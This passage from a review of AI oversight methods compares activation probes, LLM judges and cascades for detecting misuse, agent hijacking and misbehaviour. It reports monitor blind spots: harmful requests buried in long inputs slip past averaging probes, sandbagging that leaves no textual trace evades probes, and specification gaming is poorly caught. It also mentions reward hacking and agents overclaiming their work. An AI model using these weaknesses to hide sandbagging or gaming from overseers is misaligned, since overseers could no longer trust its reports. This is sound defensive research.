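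Holding out part of the data, the usual precaution, would not have exposed the word-count shortcut. When Abbasi and colleagues trained on four AgentDrift domains and tested on the fifth, word counts still scored between 0.98 and 0.996, presumably because the templates were much the same in every domain. Operators need a test set from a different source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can matter for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal states. The classifiers were trained on a collection of 18 datasets. Their AUROC was 8 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, than in tests on a dataset they had never seen. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the datasets differed in ways that a shortcut could use.

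A monitored party may also adapt to a rule once it knows the rule, and ordinary test scores don't allow for this.

### Most alerts are still false

A monitor that ranks unfamiliar runs well can still overwhelm reviewers. The table applies the error rates that Abbasi and colleagues measured to a hypothetical 1,000 sessions, 20 of them (2%) hijacked. The logistic regression is the version with tool counts, trained on AgentDrift.

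| Detector | AgentDrift: alerts (real ones) | Precision | AgentDojo: alerts (real ones) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 203 (15) | 7.6% | 224 (4 or 5) | 2% |
| Monitor on Llama | 233 (17) | 7.3% | 188 (18) | 9.6% |
| Monitor on Claude | 324 (17) | 5.4% | 55 (18) | 32% |

On AgentDojo, the logistic regression's precision equals the share of hijacked sessions, so a reviewer would do as well by picking sessions at random. The monitor finds nearly all the hijacks, but on Llama more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. Of the versions in the table, a team could reasonably use only the one on Claude, and only on one of the two benchmarks. Its 32% is uncertain, with a plausible range of 20% to 59%, because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless runs. Some of its flags were actually refusals, because the released software counts a step as suspicious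 if the model gives no usable answer.

Three trained detectors had higher precision on AgentDrift. The network that reads tool names reached 24%, and the detector that reads step embeddings reached more than 90%. The word-count detector raised no false alarms there because of the templates. On AgentDojo it raised no alerts, so a team that had trusted its AgentDrift result would have missed every attack and seen no sign of a problem.

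### Untrained judges across kinds of misbehaviour

Hijacking is a favorable case for an untrained judge because the question is clear, namely whether the user asked for the action. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 language models as monitors on a vaguer question and a wider range of conduct. It has 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one good and one bad response to the same kind of task. The basic prompt tells the monitor to decide whether a response shows misbehaviour but doesn't define the word.

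There are three kinds of bad responses. Safety violations include insecure code and help with harmful requests. In sycophancy, a model gives up a correct answer after a hint, such as a user saying they are certain of a wrong one. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be checked. The table gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate for four of the monitors.

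| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% | 29%, 25% | 18%, 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% | 33%, 21% | 10%, 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40% | 24%, 18% | 21%, 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% | 49%, 14% | 38%, 47% |

If a monitor flagged responses at random, its miss rate and false alarm rate would add up to 100%, whatever share it flagged. Measured by this total, specification gaming is the hardest kind for every model here except GPT-4o-mini, with totals of 75% to 85% for the other three. DeepSeek's miss rate is only 10%, mainly because it flags nearly everything. The sycophancy cases are easier than they appear from miss rates alone, perhaps because the bad response always ends in a wrong answer, which a judge can catch by solving the problem itself.

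Asking the monitor to quote evidence lowered Gemini's overall miss rate from 15% to 7% but raised its false alarm rate from 36% to 58%. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt had similarly mixed effects. The benchmark mostly tested cheap models, and stronger ones now exist, so an operator could probably get better rates today. The uneven performance across types of misbehaviour is harder to dismiss, and it means that an operator who has tested a judge on insecure code knows rather little about how well it will spot gaming.

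Training the monitor helped only with the kind of misbehaviour it was trained on. After fine-tuning on secure and insecure code, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%.

A second experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model, suggests that this result mostly reflects a more cautious monitor rather than a serious loss of skill. The same training raised the miss rate on gaming from 43% to 90% and lowered the false alarm rate from 47% to 1%. The untrained model was close to guessing, and just over half of its flags were right on this balanced test. The trained model hardly ever flagged anything unfamiliar, but about nine in ten of its flags were right. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed cases.

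### Applying a policy without labels

An operator can avoid some of the vagueness by writing down what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models that take a written policy and a piece of content, then reason about whether the content breaks the policy. For instance, a gaming forum could write rules about posts that discuss cheating and apply them the same day. A traditional classifier learns the rules indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means relabelling and retraining. OpenAI recommends its approach for new or fast-changing harms, and for operators who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier.

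This works only if the judge follows the policy it is given rather than its own idea of what is harmful. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by giving judges strict and lenient versions of the same policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from repeating an identical prompt. These numbers suggest that the judges responded much more to a policy's meaning than to its wording, although Weng and colleagues call the two effects comparable in strength.

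Some faster models do worse. *LPG* (2026) examined guardrails (filters on what goes into or comes out of an AI system) that take a written policy as input but answer without reasoning first. When the researchers deleted the one rule that a conversation had broken, the verdict stayed "unsafe". The verdicts evidently depended mostly on the content, not the rules. Operators can run the same check on their own judge with little effort.

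Long policies are difficult even for strong models. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list 54.0% of the time when each rule stood alone. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when rules affected one another, for example when a user's urgent deadline waived one requirement and imposed another. It fell to 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts that were new to the model.

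These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake among 20 rules makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes were independent, the scores would correspond to about 97%, 95% and 90% accuracy per rule. But high accuracy per rule is not very impressive, because many of the rules in each policy clearly don't apply. The drop for invented concepts is more worrying for anyone who expects a judge to handle truly new cases. General knowledge helps with a new tool that has a familiar purpose, but much less when the ideas themselves are new.

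OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a similarly strict test, in which a model had to be right about several policies at once. The larger safeguard model was right on all of them 46.3% of the time, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models. Internally, it often starts a new product with strict written policies and revises them as it learns about the risks, which is faster than retraining a classifier. In some recent launches, the extra reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

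## How do activation probes compare with language model monitors?

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running a second language model over everything the first one reads and writes could double the cost if the two are about equally capable. An activation probe avoids most of the added cost by reusing calculations the monitored model has already made.

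An activation probe resembles the formula in the Hodgkin's disease study, which combined features that pathologists had rated. The monitored model turns the text into numbers, and the probe combines them using fixed weights. If language models, like the pathologists, take in more information than they use in their verdicts, a probe could do well for the same reason the formula did.

### From internal states to a probability

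A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an internal state for the token, a list of several thousand numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. A probe usually takes the states from one layer near the middle.

The simplest common design is the mean-pooled linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's state by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a score for the token, and averages the scores over the text:

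score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score + b)))

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ to xₙ are their states, w is the list of weights, and b is a starting value. Suppose each state has only two numbers, the weights are 0.6 and −0.2, and a text has three tokens with states (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 2). The token scores are then 1.0, −0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.2. Adding a starting value of 0.3 gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62.

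Researchers fit the weights as in any logistic regression, on states stored while the model processes labelled conversations. The monitored model itself doesn't change.

A probe adds very little computation because it reads hidden states the monitored model has already computed. If each state has 8,192 numbers, the probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while a separate judge with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion.

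A probe's weights don't give understandable reasons for its output, though. A parole officer can understand a formula's weight for past convictions, but the numbers in a model's internal state have no names, and a concept such as danger is usually spread over many of them. The token scores can show which words triggered the probe, but not why.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes on conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The team first asked it for a range of situations, then for realistic messages in various tones, lengths and languages. They dropped ambiguous examples and used a word-count classifier to remove those whose label was obvious from words like "minor"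 or "trivial".

The 6,461 test cases came from six other collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with tool-using assistants. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half the cases in each collection were high-stakes. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best designs averaged over the whole text, either equally or with learned weights that let some tokens count for more.

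The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on this unfamiliar material, matching language model monitors of 8 to 12 billion parameters with about a millionth of the compute. Larger models did better than the probes when given only instructions. The size of the model that probes can match also varies between studies. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes matched a separate classifier only 2% of the size of the monitored model.

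At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. If 2% of conversations were high-stakes, about 47% of the probe's alerts and 53% of the language model's would be correct. The alerts would be similarly reliable, but the probe would miss more cases. Both would probably do worse in practice because the test sets left out the ambiguous conversations.

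Adding 32 labelled examples from the dataset it would be tested on noticeably improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the best language model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the language models the same examples, so this is another comparison in which only one side had the labels. The result is still useful to an operator, since labelling 32 examples takes little effort and refitting a probe takes little computing power.

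The language models also had to answer without reasoning first. McKenzie and colleagues gave each model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. This made refusals less of a problem, but a model allowed to reason first might have scored higher.

GPT-4o labelled all the data, so the probe may partly model GPT-4o's opinions, much as Goldberg's formulas modelled clinicians' judgments. McKenzie and colleagues checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement, so this seems a moderate worry.

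Hand-written test cases revealed cruder mistakes. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the word "emergency" was removed. It could also miss a request about "responsible money laundering" or a harmful request added to a three-day Barcelona itinerary. The latter would be expected of a method that averages over the text.

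### Why long inputs defeat an average

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same weakness on a much larger scale when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes, which read the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini models given written instructions. All test sets differed in some way from the training data.

The table compares two Gemini monitors with a simple linear probe and the probe the team selected for further work. The last row is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

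| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Mean-pooled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary long inputs | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| False alarms, harmless short security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed, short harmful requests | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed, harmful requests in long inputs | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
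| Missed, harmful over several turns | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues found that Flash and Pro did slightly better than every probe, although they write at one point that their best probe design outperforms all the language models. The uncertainties are wide, so the better probes can fairly be called comparable to Flash and Pro. Small differences in the first row can still matter. Among a million ordinary short requests, Flash would raise about 3,000 false alarms and the selected probe about 7,000. The comparison also put Pro at a slight disadvantage, because it was allowed only minimal reasoning.

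The linear probe missed nearly every harmful request in long inputs because it averages its scores over all tokens. The team had hidden short requests in code, producing inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +8 each, and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it score −2 each. The average score is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for the code alone.

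The selected probe averages only within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This detects the buried request, but a longer text also gives the probe more chances to find something that looks suspicious. Two designs that relied on single highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long inputs. Training on long inputs is another remedy, which cut one probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1% but made training 22 times as expensive.

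The exact weights mattered much less than which parts of the text went into the sum, which fits what Dawes found about weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, producing 100 sets of weights. Picking the best set on validation data typically lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with a middling set, while changing the design lowered it from 6.4% for the linear probe to 2.5% for the best design.

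### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

An operator can combine the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, where the probe scores every case and a language model reads only some of them. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system clears requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a Gemini monitor.

Combining the probe with Flash, and sending Flash only about 8% of requests, gave a lower error than using either alone. A cascade of the two that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request also had a lower error than Flash. The margins are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap, but the saving is clear. Sending more than the optimal share of requests to Flash made the results worse.

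That can happen only if the two monitors make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues also saw signs of this, since combining the probe with a weaker language model still improved on both. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 study by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, also found that the errors of probes and separate classifiers are relatively independent. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of that month's research, describes the cost saving from such combinations as dramatic and reports a lower error rate.

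The cascade of McKenzie and colleagues ranks all cases by probe score, sends those closest to the middle of the ranking to the language model, and averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scoring 40% of the cases, the cascade did as well as that model scoring all of them. It came close to the best result of Llama 3.3 70B, but didn't beat it, using a fraction of the compute.

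Both designs assume that the probe gives an uncertain score when it is likely to be wrong. If it scores a harmful request as clearly harmless, the language model never sees that request. A cascade built on the mean-pooled linear probe would therefore have been a poor defence against long inputs, where a harmful request may barely change the average and so look like ordinary code. Operators should test the probe alone on the cases it clears, because good average results for the cascade can hide these misses.

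A monitor can also combine a prompt and a probe within one model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI's interpretability team, asks the model about the behaviour of interest and applies a probe to the resulting internal states. This worked better than either asking or probing alone, needed few labels and generalised well to new data. It uses more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the question.

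### Do probes detect anything that isn't in the text?

So far, the case for probes has been mostly that they cost less to run than language model judges. A more ambitious hope is that probes could detect intentions that a model hides from a judge reading only its text, since the model might still represent those intentions internally.

An early study, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, 2025), reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for distinguishing honest from deceptive responses. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Those chats were unrelated to deception, so the false positive rate could be much higher on honest answers given in situations that encourage deception.

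The study acknowledges that its probes were trained on simple data not meant to be realistic, including prompts that tell a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. It also acknowledges that the probes were tested in simpler settings than those that motivate the research, and concludes that their current performance is insufficient for a robust defence.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about probe results. Researchers often produce a bad behaviour by asking for it in the system prompt, or study models that describe it in their reasoning. A probe that reads the activations on those tokens may detect the request or description instead of the behaviour. Filtering out such tokens lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

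The study also trained models to misbehave without ever mentioning it, the kind of case for which people hoped to use probes. On sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, the probes' AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. On biased answers it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

Probes for harmful intent can depend on particular words too. *The Illusion of Intent*, another 2026 ICML study, found that their AUROC fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were missing. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the edited text still contained cues the probes associated with the wrong label. The probes relied heavily on vocabulary, but the internal states may still contain information about intent.

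A probe's reliance on text matters more for some monitoring jobs than for others. A user who wants help with a cyberattack normally has to ask for it, so the evidence is in the text and the probe can work. A model that sandbags may leave no such evidence, so the probe could miss it.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of access to a model's internal states more directly. In one task, a user hinted at an answer before a model judged whether a person in an anecdote had behaved badly. The monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the model's verdict. Some monitors read the internal states from the original run, while others read states from a replay in which the same model processed the same exchange with a different layout, an added system prompt or a paraphrased question. The monitors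 were small trained additions to the model, which can use much more of its internal state than a linear probe can.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Same models without training for the task | 0.64–0.80 |
| How strongly the model preferred its answer | 0.92–0.96 |
| Replay, question paraphrased | 0.87–0.91 |
| Replay, same words in a different layout | 0.95–0.97 |
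| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |

The original states were consistently best, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest replay. A monitor can therefore get most of the benefit from anything that runs the same text through the same model. Training on labels made a much bigger difference. The second row would have pleased Dawes: one number, the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers, predicted nearly as well as the trained monitors. (It does require access to the original run.)

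Original states helped more on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour, so they may be useful mainly in unusual cases. Other results also suggest that internal states can reveal something a judge misses. Probes clearly beat GPT-5.2 on one or two of Ivanova and colleagues' reasoning tasks, though word counts did well on some of the same material. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Given the ICML results, any such claim needs to be tested with the telltale words removed.

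### Probes in use by late 2026

The most detailed recent comparison favors probes more than earlier ones did. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and, unlike a simple weighted sum, keeps a running memory of the conversation. The team trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation within a longer conversation.

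They compared the probe with three language model monitors that read each chunk together with what came before it. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, the best of the three at catching harm in long conversations. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

| Test | Probe: harmful caught, harmless flagged | Kimi K3: harmful caught, harmless flagged |
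|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 93.1%, 10.8% | 72.7%, 7.2% |
| Whole conversations | 94.1%, 5.4% | 92.6%, 5.9% |
| Single requests | 78.7%, 5.7% | 75.5%, 2.9% |

The probe's big advantage over the language model monitor is in locating harm within a conversation. The two are nearly equal at this setting in detecting whether a conversation contains any harm, though the probe led by more at a stricter setting (80% against 65%). The probe did better on chunks partly because it flags them more readily, but it also ranked them better across all thresholds that flag up to 10% of harmless chunks, with a rescaled AUROC of 0.88 against 0.78.

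Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks came from conversations that contained harm. In those conversations, it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the team read some of these flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so measuring against these labels may understate the probe's accuracy.

The labels favored the probe in another way. They came from a language model that worked through a fixed series of policy questions, with several calls per chunk. The probe was trained on a million of these verdicts, while Kimi K3 got a written policy and one call. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can outperform a quick judge without being better than the slow one that labeled its training data. The probe is still worthwhile for an operator, because the slow judge runs only during training and the probe then applies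 an approximation of it to every token.

Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms than the probe on harmless coding sessions, where false alarms matter most. Of 3,217 sessions, it flagged 0.03% (about one), while the probe flagged 0.56% (about 18). The rates aren't strictly comparable because Kimi K3 read whole sessions and used separate thresholds. But the language models also raised fewer false alarms on single requests, which suggests that they are better at recognising ordinary work.

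The claim of "almost no cost" also needs some qualification. When the probe shared the four processors that ran Beam, the service produced 4.8% less text at 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor then fell by about a fifth. The probe's calculations take little compute, but holding back each word until its score arrives takes time. Software for running probes is becoming easier to get. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a free library that lets a probe either stop a response before the next token or monitor it without delaying it.

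OpenAI uses probes as the bottom layer of a larger monitoring system. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the probes check every token a model produces during the monitored work and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers above the probes as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Probes need very little, so most of that presumably goes to the layers above them.

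Probes also need maintenance that judges don't. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that companies keep changing their models while a probe's weights stay fixed. An update can alter the model's internal states even when the text looks the same, so the operator has to retest the probe after each update and may have to refit it. Like other trained classifiers, a probe also needs new labels whenever the policy changes.

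## How consistent are language model judges?

Judging the same transcript twice with a language model can produce different verdicts for four reasons. The model's output may vary between identical runs. Someone may have changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers or the wording of the instructions. The company running the judge may have switched to a different model, or the provider may have released a new version of the old one. A fixed formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, although refitting it on new data changes its scores.

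### Repeating the same call

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. The temperature setting controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. Even then, verdicts sometimes change. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on standard collections of chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects, but did not test, that this happens because cloud services process many requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in a model's calculations.

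Most of this variation comes from close calls. Gemini flipped about 40% of the time on the items where its verdict ever changed, which implies that all of its inconsistency came from roughly one item in eight.

Judges are about as repeatable in oversight work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 runs in which an agent hadn't looked at everything it was supposed to, and decide whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. The judge read each run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which covers agents facing risky actions, three judges each assessed every case three times and gave the same verdict all three times on 86.6% to 98.8% of cases.

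*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much higher average flip rate of 13.6% over 50 trials. But the two judges were small, older OpenAI models at temperature 1, and the answers they compared were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the figure mixes random variation with sensitivity to order.

### Order, wording and answer format

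A language model judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this bias in some of 21 judges that gave about 541,000 verdicts. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. But when they were shown every pair in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, whereas a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 50% of the time. Stronger judges can largely avoid this bias, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did by staying within half a percentage point of 50%.

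Most oversight judges assess one record at a time, so their instructions and answer scale matter more than order. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales into 120 judge designs. Each design rated more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, the designs' average ratings differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. But changing only the scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems on toxicity, probably because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

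In a second task, 60 judge designs marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and more detailed prompts barely changed that. This figure is slightly inflated, because the correct mark for 553 of the answers was based on agreement among the judges themselves. More detailed prompts did change the type of mistake. With the shortest prompt, 81% of a judge's errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52% for the longest. An operator who checks only accuracy would miss this shift, which could matter a lot if one kind of error does more harm than the other.

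Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested two trained toxicity classifiers, which rated sentences 0.82 and 1.03 points too low on average, while the judges were off by 0.16. This is weaker evidence for judges than it looks, because the classifiers estimate how likely a sentence is to be toxic, not how toxic it is, and the researchers rescaled that probability to the 1–7 scale. The rescaling may explain much of the gap, and a few labelled sentences could be enough to correct it.

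### Changing the model

The choice of model mattered more than any other design choice in the exam task. Two designs that differed only in their model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers and on 36.5% of the 47 most ambiguous ones.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) found far larger differences. The study used 189 interviews with people who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", which each scored every interview. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. In a further 86 interviews, the figures were similar, at 26.2% and 13.0%.

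Very little of this variation was random. Lin read the models' answer probabilities instead of having them generate an answer, and repeating a set of prompts changed only 1 of 500 decisions. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but at the questionnaire's usual threshold Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral 80. About 30 in 100 had screened positive on the questionnaire itself. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share flagged by 21 percentage points.

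On average, two raters with AUROCs of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of people. Nearly all of this disagreement arose because some raters flagged more people than others, so resetting their thresholds helped. Using 40 labelled interviews to reset them, Lin cut the disagreement to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because the raters also ranked people differently. When each had to flag the same number of people, two raters still disagreed on 18% of them.

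All of Lin's models had 21 billion parameters or fewer and answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated. The exam task suggests that current frontier judges may well vary less, but two judges with the same AUROC may still flag different cases.

### New versions of the same judge

Operators often have less control over when a provider retires a model than over when they change a prompt. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which were released about seven months apart. On 60 submissions, it fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions. When an unchanged model repeated its reviews, at most five papers in a sample of about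 24 switched between acceptable and not acceptable.

The newer judge was stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. On the smaller sample, Opus 4.6 favored 82% of papers and Opus 5.5 favored 12%, while human reviewers favored 31%. The gap remained when both versions were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Much of the change came from the critiques the models wrote before giving a rating. When Guo removed the scores from the reviews and swapped the critiques between versions, the newer version's critiques alone lowered the share accepted by 35 percentage points.

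A new version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on a fixed set of research proposals and found that Qwen became more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it tested altered how severely judges graded essays, and that the direction of the change was inconsistent even within one model family.

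Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new version of a judge can change, each with its own remedy. If it is uniformly harsher or more lenient, the operator can recalibrate its scores. If it ranks cases differently, the operator has to rescore the old cases. If it stops telling cases apart, the operator shouldn't use it. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Each of the three updates replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, though scoring the proposals twice with the same version would also replace some. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which problem a new version has.

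### How noise limits accuracy

Suppose a judge's score has a stable part, which is the same in every run, and a random part. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variation in scores, and it equals the correlation between two runs. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how random error weakens a correlation, and *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) applies the rule to noisy human ratings. For a judge, it becomes

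observed accuracy = true correlation × √reliability

where the true correlation is the one the judge's scores would have with the outcome if nothing in them were random. Averaging k independent runs raises the reliability r of a single run to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) uses for a panel of five judges. With a true correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.50, the two formulas give:

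| Runs averaged | Reliability | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The first few extra runs help most, and no number of runs can take accuracy past 0.60. If a judge rates long transcripts as too suspicious, it makes that error in every run, so averaging does not remove it. The formula counts such an error as part of the stable score, so a strong bias can raise reliability while lowering the true correlation. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that, in practice, more repeated judging kept reducing random error but left some bias.

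Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more repeatable but gives it no new information. A judge that would otherwise call a run "bad" 60% of the time may call it "bad" every time at temperature zero, which hides how close the decision was. If the judge reasons before answering, it will also tend to repeat the same reasoning, including any mistake that other sampled answers might have outvoted. Repeatability is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical scores on repeated runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but Llama agreed less with human ratings.

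Some published reliability figures don't describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a common coefficient for how well the items on a marking checklist agree with one another, and got 0.522 for a judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient depended mostly on how much the answers differed in quality.

### Errors that judges share

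Using several models or wordings can cancel errors that repeating one judge leaves in place. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to plan this with generalizability theory, a method that divides the variation in scores by source. Leaving out one smaller term, reliability for ranking cases is

C / (C + W/w + M/m + R/(w × m × r))

C is the variation due to differences between cases. W measures how much changing the wording reorders the cases, M measures the same for changing the model, and R is the variation between runs. The lowercase letters are the number of wordings, the number of models, and the number of runs per combination.

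Suppose C is 50, W is 10, M is 20 and R is 20, so that one call has a reliability of 0.50. Averaging four runs of the same judge raises reliability to 0.59, because it shrinks only R. Averaging one run from each of four models takes the same number of calls but raises reliability to 0.71, because it shrinks M as well. But C includes any mistake that all the models make, so even a reliability close to 1 wouldn't prove that the panel is right.

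Models do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

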